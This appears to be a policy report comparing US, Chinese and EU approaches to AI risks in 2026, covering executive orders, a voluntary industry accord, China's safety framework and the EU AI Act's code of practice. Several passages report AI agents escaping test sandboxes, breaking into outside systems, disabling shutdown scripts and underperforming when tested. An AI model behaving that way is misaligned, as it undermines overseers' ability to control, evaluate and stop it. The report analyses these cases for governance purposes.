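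The administration was willing to impose binding rules elsewhere. Its plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The requirement addresses a catastrophic risk, but one that comes from malicious people.

### Seven requests to Congress

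On 20 March 2026 the White House (2026) published its National Policy Framework for AI, which sets out what Congress should and should not legislate on.

| Area | Main requests | Nearest of the four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Parental controls, age checks, and features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm | Manipulation, by implication |
| Communities | Stable household electricity prices, faster permits for data centres, action against AI scams | Manipulation, as fraud |
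| Creators | Leave copyright disputes to the courts; consider protection against digital replicas of people | Manipulation, as impersonation |
| Free speech | Stop the government from pressing AI providers to alter content for partisan ends | Concentration of power, in government hands |
| Innovation | Regulatory sandboxes, access to federal data, no new AI regulator | None |
| Workforce | AI training in existing programmes; more research on changes in work | Job displacement |
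| Federal framework | Override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" | None |

The language on jobs is softer than in 2025. The word "displacement" no longer appears, and the White House instead recommends that Congress study "task-level workforce realignment". On concentration of power, the White House wants to restrain only the federal government, and only over speech.

The White House's recommendations to Congress do not mention loss of control. In the closest passage, the White House asks Congress to ensure that security agencies can understand "frontier AI model capabilities and any associated national security considerations", which is too vague to show whether loss of control is included. The White House also wrote that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development", although some states have their own laws on frontier developers. If Congress followed these recommendations,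 it would remove state rules on how companies build powerful models without replacing them with federal ones.

*Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the framework contains no draft legislation and rates the chance of enactment in an election year as remote. The framework also asks that states not penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. The analysis finds that this conflicts with product liability law, which often holds manufacturers responsible for foreseeable misuse. For example, a carmaker whose brakes failed above the speed limit could hardly defend itself by saying that speeding is illegal. Depending on how Congress wrote the rule, AI developers might get a defence that carmakers lack.

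### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the Treasury secretary and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. Officials drafted an order allowing the government to examine such models before release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

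Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency get 60 days to develop, with other agencies, a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
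3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

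Every step that involves a company is voluntary. The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, who may well get it before the public does, although news reports generally describe the period as the month before public release.

The test covers only hacking, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens or deceiving its evaluators and still fall below the threshold. Job displacement, concentration of power, manipulation and loss of control are absent from the order. Its section on crime is about "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", which assumes that a person is behind the attack.

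The order also does not specify what happens if officials discover something alarming. It directs existing agencies to set a threshold, but crossing it leads only to an invitation to share the model, and no one has to delay a release.

### From 90 days to 30

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) compares the signed text with earlier drafts. The main change is to the length of access, which an early outline had asked to be 90 days. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), a summary by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. The signed version also requires the commerce secretary to work through the director of NIST, which the draft did not.

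The new version of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials cannot use the order as the legal basis for one. Congress could still create such a requirement, and so could an agency with authority from another law. Defense One therefore overstates the clause when it reports that the new version forbids agencies to impose licensing.

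The rest of the text changed little. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who found the signed order almost identical to the leaked version that Trump had refused to sign.

The same commentary welcomes the shorter period but calls the scheme a "de facto mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance and permitting requirement", because no sensible company would refuse to take part. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute was milder, telling O'Brien that the order was a step in the right direction but that the NSA director's discretion set a "dangerous precedent" and could be used against companies in dispute with the government. Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so the concern was plausible. Because the test is classified, outsiders will also find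 it hard to tell whether a decision was fair.

The White House replied to such fears on social media on the day of the signing. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", it wrote, saying that this would harm free speech and innovation. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but criticised the administration for having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

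The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) compares Trump's order to the voluntary testing commitments that Biden obtained from leading developers in 2023. This comparison is more accurate than the one in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), which calls the order a full circle. Biden's own order imposed duties on developers, and its definition included weapons and evasion of human control.

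### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out, so for now the new term legally covers spam filters as well as the most capable models. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

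Outside US federal documents, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human ability. A search of federal documents for the word will now return texts on customer service software, and officials no longer have an obvious term for machines beyond human control. Older documents keep their wording, and some agencies were still using "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

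### The Accord and its deadlines

On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord's wording. The companies promised four layers of control, and on 3 December they agreed on dates.

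| Layer | What each company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
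| External auditor | To have outsiders assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The list of companies in December includes SpaceX where the September reports have xAI. Musk runs both.

The Accord has no penalties. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

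The deadlines are also less strict than they appear. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work. There is also no deadline for publishing their findings. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American outlet Semafor. A company could therefore meet every deadline with a narrow list of areas and an audit that has only just begun.

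People in the room judged the Accord differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Many Americans were closer to Amodei's view. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good.

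### What changed the administration's position

Two separate developments pushed the White House towards the documents of 2026. The first was Mythos, which showed that an American company could build something that threatened banks and hospitals if the wrong people got hold of it. Mythos led fairly directly to the June order.

The second came from the companies' own tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. The Accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" is evidently a response to these cases.

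The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes growing scrutiny of AI safety and local opposition to data centres before the November midterm elections. These pressures probably help explain why Trump wanted a public agreement, but its voluntary form owes more to his dislike of regulation.

### Catastrophic risk or national security?

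These events may suggest that the administration has come to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Accord offers some support for this reading, since it is the first of Trump's four texts to list companies' monitoring of alignment as a commitment, and it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers during a test is also a small loss of control, even if officials use a different term.

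None of the four texts describes an outcome that people could not reverse, provides for testing for the abilities that lead to it, or sets a point at which developers must stop. A government that had accepted that AI poses a catastrophic risk would presumably do all three. Several technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development before the September meeting, but the Accord's four layers do not regulate its pace. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus was far blunter. According to Basu, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

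More of the evidence supports the other reading, that the administration treats AI chiefly as a matter of security and competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the June order presents AI as a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector". The NSA decides which models count, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines. Trump objected to the first draft out of concern for the American lead over China. The same view can explain the strict rules on DNA suppliers and the near silence on concentration of power, since officials who want American companies to dominate the world have little reason to call those companies' size a risk.

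This explanation is incomplete, because the administration has also asked companies to prevent models from breaking into systems without authorisation, even though there may be no foreign enemy or criminal to blame. Since September 2026, it appears to have recognised this one narrow kind of loss of control and left the remedy to the companies. It will have gone further, and returned to the third example in Biden's order, if the definition of "critical areas" turns out to include models that deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown.

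## China: the AI Safety Governance Framework and what followed

China's main official text on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), covers models that deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown. It describes models that kept working after a user told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published it on 14 September 2026, two weeks before Trump and the six executives signed the White House Accord. It is unclear whether the Accord covers models that deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown.

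This is the third version of the framework in three years. The first listed loss of control last among its risks and described it as a risk of future AI, while the third includes cases that have already happened.

### Who writes the framework and what force it has

TC260 releases each version during China's annual Cybersecurity Week in September. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, guides the work. For version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of the CAC's own technical centres among the authors. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) notes that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the developers who receive the guidance also helped to write it.

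The framework is not binding, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law in Beijing, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company. A company that ignores it may therefore have a harder time with its regulator.

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the US NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 first identifies a risk and a remedy, then plans the technical standards the remedy requires and invites companies and institutes to help draft them. A standard becomes binding when the authorities make it compulsory or write it into a rule. TC260 published its first plan for these standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework. In March 2026 it set up a working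 group solely for AI safety, chaired by the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC has grown cautious about new laws and keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework. China still has no comprehensive AI law. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that research into broader legislation was accelerating, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

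### The four risks in versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those from its use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 added a third category, "derivative risks", for the wider effects of mass adoption on society and the environment.

| Risk | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
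|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | AI is "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" | "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" |
| Concentration of power | Foreign export restrictions; a growing "intelligence divide" between regions | No major change reported by Sheehan and Singer or SESEC |
| Manipulation | "Information cocoons" and "cognitive warfare" | Also emotional dependence on AI through "anthropomorphic interaction" |
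| Loss of control | AI may gather resources, copy itself and try to "seize control from humans" | A sudden leap in intelligence may come first; "circuit breakers and one-click control" as a remedy |

The passage on employment changed the most. In 2024 TC260 wrote about people's views of work. A year later, in a sentence that Sheehan and Singer quote, it said that labour loses value as a factor of production, so demand for it falls. This is blunter than the White House's "task-level workforce realignment", although the sentence gives no number of jobs and no date. Geopolitechs attributes the warning about job displacement to version 1.0, but the 2024 text does not contain it. Nor does that text include any measure to protect employment, since TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and other ministries handle employment policy.

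In version 2.0, TC260 also uses "loss of control" to describe a form of misuse, in which extremists and terrorists might obtain knowledge about missiles and weapons of mass destruction through AI. One remedy is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data, as version 1.0 had already recommended. But TC260 is also concerned about systems that retrieve outside documents while answering a question, and filtering the training data does not prevent such retrieval.

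Version 2.0 of the framework gives more weight than its predecessor to the risk of AI escaping human control. It adds "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. An appendix begins with human control and requires that people "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. The framework also includes circuit breakers and one-click controls as ways to halt a system in an extreme situation.

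Such switches work only on systems that the operator still runs. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and they cannot switch off copies that run on other people's computers. Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, but they find fault with its remedy, a more thorough assessment of inherited flaws. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that developers cannot update or repair every copy of an open model, and that users may remove its safeguards.

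### From a listed risk to a rule

The framework matches groups of risks with technical countermeasures, and adds governance measures for the authorities and guidelines for developers and users. The labelling of AI-generated material shows how an entry on the list can become an obligation:

1. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that without clear labels, people may not know that they are dealing with AI or where a text or video came from.
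2. As a technical countermeasure, it told developers to label outputs clearly.
3. As a governance measure, it called for standards and regulations on two types of label: explicit ones that users can see or hear, and implicit ones in the file's data.
4. By October 2025, some of the labelling standards in TC260's plan were final and in force, according to Sheehan and Singer.
5. In 2026 the authorities turned from writing rules to actively supervising companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, which includes labelling among the areas with new or newly implemented rules.

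The first four steps took about a year, but labelling was an easy case because China already had rules on synthetic media, labels are cheap, and an inspector can check whether one is there. It is much harder to write a standard for whether people could still stop a system that resists being shut down.

Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on the system's level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale. If a company used the same model to write descriptions for a few hundred online shops and to advise patients in thousands of hospitals, the medical product would get a higher grade because more depends on it and more people use it.

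Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard, and this was still among its drafting priorities in April 2026. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". It is also better suited to grading products than to addressing loss of control. A developer's newest model may have no users outside the laboratory and no fixed application, so only its intelligence would raise its grade. Version 1.0 had proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", which could cover such a model, but TC260 did not specify the threshold.

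The officials behind version 3.0 want to check companies through a combination of self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). One of them, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

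### Manipulation as a matter of content

Chinese regulators deal with manipulation largely by controlling content. According to Sheehan and Singer, politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary reasons. In version 1.0, TC260 listed false information alongside threats to "ideological security", and worried that social media bots could gain "agenda-setting power". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that hostile use of AI could endanger the country's political, institutional and ideological security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

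Content control overlaps only partly with protection against manipulation. Censors and opponents of manipulation would both object to a fake video of a run on a bank. But censors may also remove an accurate article that embarrasses the government, even though it doesn't manipulate readers. And a state broadcaster that used AI to adapt its message to each viewer's fears would be manipulating people, but censors would have no reason to remove the content.

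Some Chinese rules protect individuals directly. Creating an AI avatar in someone's likeness without their consent is illegal, according to *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. The rules on human-like companion services matter more here because they concern lonely users, whom labels do little to protect.

According to Legal 500, China introduced or implemented rules on companion services, among other subjects, in 2026. But in April, a security standard for "anthropomorphic" services was still on TC260's list of drafting priorities. In version 3.0, TC260 also addresses robots that keep people company or help care for them. It warns that human-like design can lead to emotional dependence and manipulation, which can cause psychological harm.

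### AI agents and version 3.0

AI agents became a practical problem for Chinese officials in early 2026, when one called OpenClaw spread rapidly. The industry ministry, the national emergency response centre for computer security and the Ministry of State Security issued guidance or warnings, according to AI Safety in China. The security ministry's guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", drew more than a million views on one social network.

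On 8 May the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry published a joint policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first to treat agents as a subject of governance in their own right. Users are to keep "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions", in Forkast's translation, which closely resembles the appendix to version 2.0, published eight months earlier. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The policy's title describes it as "Implementation Opinions", a form that Chinese ministries use to set a direction rather than to create offences, although Forkast calls it a regulation.

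Version 3.0 has separate headings for the risks of agents and robots, and an appendix on managing agents. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its development may become too fast for people to foresee or control. Russia's ethics code also mentions recursive self-improvement but doesn't describe the danger.

The section on model risks is the most specific. In it, TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, conceal its abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports that some models disabled their shutdown scripts, some deliberately performed worse once they detected that they were being tested, and some broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It concludes that these behaviours call into question whether people can interrupt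 AI systems and whether safety tests are valid.

Another passage covers agents that launch a cyberattack on their own initiative while doing a legitimate task. By contrast, the American order of June 2026 is written as if a person were behind every attack.

TC260 does not name the models, but at least one example is Chinese. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, developed by Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

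### How high loss of control ranks

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said governments had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute concerned with superintelligence, presents this as a warning that AI could escape human control. That goes a little further than the speech, which did not describe such an escape and was mostly about development and cooperation.

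Xi's words entered official guidance two months later, when TC260 included the same sequence of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response in version 3.0 of the framework, under the principle of preventing loss of control. The preface also promises to look for answers to four "questions of the times", evidently the four that Xi posed in Shanghai, the first of which is how to get along with thinking machines.

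The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, had been less worried. In November 2025 it proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to AI Safety in China. It rated data leaks from chatbots a medium priority because they are common but do relatively little damage. It rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because, although the harm would be very severe, CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

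A ranking like this can help a ministry allocate inspectors this year. But it marks a danger down twice for being new, once for low likelihood and once for immature technology, so it works poorly for irreversible harm. It also predates the Kimi K3 incident, Xi's speech and version 3.0, so it is weak evidence of what officials think now.

In February 2026 CAICT itself added tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark. This is consistent with the ranking, since CAICT had called for preparation. It is unclear when the new tests will produce results. The categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and the first results showed that many agents on users' own devices did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. In 2025 CAICT published results only for hallucinations and for the security of coding models. It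 rated two of 15 coding models high-risk and nine medium-risk, and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told AFP that Chinese policy concentrates on "real, present-day harms" and treats AI as a technology that regulation can manage, like electricity or the car. He added that recent incidents and the automation of AI development had made the technology a higher priority. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen named six principal risks of AI, including one to the security of the political regime, while Beijing rejected American proposals to slow development.

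Loss of control has become much more important in China's official language and standards plans since 2024. It still ranks below political content, for which companies have binding duties. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the central government explicit power to suspend the development of systems that threaten humanity's survival. The framework leaves such decisions to principles and voluntary safeguards.

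### Foreign and domestic readers

There are some signs that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for foreigners, in which case its warnings could be little more than diplomacy. Every version has an official English translation, and TC260 wrote the first partly to promote consensus among governments. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms. In version 3.0, TC260 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai that China initiated.

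Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. China launched version 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week and took a different initiative to the United Nations the following week. The first version had also led to Chinese standards within months, which suggests it was more than a diplomatic gesture. Version 3.0 fits this reading, since it expects Chinese regulators to check companies against their own assessments.

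The statements in MIRI's memo are weaker evidence of domestic priorities. Many come from speeches at the United Nations, in Davos or at international conferences, where Chinese officials have reason to present their country as a responsible power. Xi's speech also had a diplomatic purpose. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes it as part of an effort to challenge American dominance. But there is still good reason to take the speech's passage on human control seriously, because it also led to a change in a technical document within China.

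### Whose power the texts leave out

TC260 treats concentration of power mainly as something that other countries do to China. Version 1.0 warns that "certain countries" may use "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supplies of chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 adds that these countries exploit technological monopolies. Xi likewise objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and said that AI should not be a solo performance by one country. The American Action Plan has the opposite aim, but it also treats power over AI as a contest between nations.

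Version 3.0 does criticize companies. TC260 notes that the makers of closed models design the safety rules on their own, that outsiders can hardly audit these rules, and that users cannot adjust them. The criticism fits a country whose developers compete through open models, but it would apply equally to a closed Chinese model.

Version 1.0 does not mention market dominance by China's own technology companies, or a small group using AI to take power within a country. It recommends strict measures against the abuse of AI to profile people's identity, preferences and "personal mindset", but does not specify whether they apply to the police and other state bodies as well as companies. Sheehan and Singer point out that for the Communist Party, AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. A reliable off switch would reduce that danger and leave more power with whoever controls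 the switch.

Zhou has addressed this more directly than TC260. He wants a comprehensive AI law that would, among other things, prevent public and private bodies from using AI to expand their power inappropriately.

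## The European Union: legal duties on manipulation and loss of control

Of the governments covered so far, only the European Union legally requires AI developers to check whether people could lose control of their models. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. Another chapter of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Under a 2025 code of practice, these risks include harmful manipulation and loss of control.

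The ban applies to finished products, such as a chatbot on a bank's website, and depends on what the product does to people. The duty to assess systemic risks applies to the underlying model, and the developer (the "provider" in the law's terms) must fulfil it before any harm occurs.

### Which models the law covers

The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

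A risk can be systemic without threatening humanity's survival. A wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could qualify, and so could a system that nobody could ever shut down.

Officials would struggle to apply this definition to every new model, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

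A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk when the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the threshold. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it or add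 criteria based on capabilities.

The European Commission can change the threshold, but its official text of *Article 51* still set it at 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026. If the experts' forecast is right, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, will have to either spread its staff over many unremarkable models or enforce the law selectively.

### Duties, powers and the amendments of 2026

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them (including by attacking them to find flaws), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

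Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents in which their AI agents left test environments.

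The law also covers some models that never go on sale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it applies to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The law therefore partly avoids a gap that British MPs found in the UK's rules, although a model that a laboratory uses only for research may still fall outside it.

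The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it postpones the rules for many "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028 and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. High-risk systems are defined by their use, such as recruitment, and the Omnibus did not postpone the separate duties on systemic risk. It left the ban on manipulation unchanged and added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that create intimate material of identifiable people without their consent and on those that create child sexual abuse material. Both new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*.

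### The code of practice, step by step

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives few details. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides them. The code is voluntary, and signing it does not prove compliance with the Act's duties, which are binding. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the law (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

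Suppose a company is about to release a model that sometimes switches off its monitoring software during tests. Under the code, the company would have to do the following:

1. *Identify.* It lists the systemic risks the model could pose, always including four that the code specifies. For each risk it writes scenarios. In one, the model disables the monitoring on the company's servers and copies its weights to an outside computer.
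2. *Analyse.* It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The tests must include open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and testers must guard against a model that deliberately performs badly.
3. *Judge acceptability.* It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also has to leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails.
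4. *Mitigate.* If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It might, for instance, retrain the model and at first give access only to vetted customers.
5. *Report.* By the release date it sends the AI Office a report with its test results, its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It generally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.

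The company must also report serious incidents, within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It counts as a cybersecurity breach if a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

CSET notes that providers must repeat the cycle until every identified risk is acceptable. The fourth step therefore contains the trigger that is missing from the American documents and from China's framework. But the developer sets that trigger, because it defines the tiers, the safety margin and the criteria for acceptability. Two companies could get identical test results and reach opposite decisions while both correctly follow their own frameworks.

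The AI Office can dispute a company's reasoning and can now impose fines, but it does not license models in advance. The report is due only when the model goes on the market, and the office can let a company acting in good faith submit the full version up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim report without delay.

### The four specified risks

Providers must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

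The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A single runaway model could meet this definition if its effects were large enough to count as systemic.

The definition fits deliberate resistance better than the gradual dependence in the British Transformation Economy scenario. A provider could truthfully report that its model shuts down on command and still miss such dependence, although the code lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of risk.

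The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". It gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

The definition includes manipulation of important decision-makers, so it covers a misaligned system that persuades a minister not to shut it down. It probably doesn't cover a company's chatbot that exploits one lonely customer, unless the chatbot does the same to many people.

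### Jobs and power as optional risks

An appendix to the code tells providers to look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to "economic security" and risks from "concentration of power". Job displacement is not on the list, so a provider would have to consider it under economic security. An earlier draft similarly included economic stability and human agency among the additional risks to consider, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*.

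A provider must consider these examples, but it decides whether its own model poses such a risk. If it concludes that the model does not, the remaining steps do not apply. If it does identify such a risk, the requirements are still looser than for the four specified risks. It must define measurable tiers for those four, but for any other risk it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

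The drafters did not explain why they left out any particular risk. The appendix says only that they considered the types, nature and sources of systemic risks, as well as international approaches. Those approaches probably influenced the choice, since the Bletchley summit had also focused on misuse and loss of control.

The legal definition also makes job displacement harder to treat as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the most advanced models. An insurer may be able to replace its claims assessors with an older, cheaper model. The number of jobs lost also depends on the decisions of thousands of employers, which a provider can hardly test before release. The provider's most direct remedy would be to make its model worse at useful work. The rules on high-risk systems govern how an employer uses AI to choose or manage staff, but not whether the employer replaces staff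 with AI.

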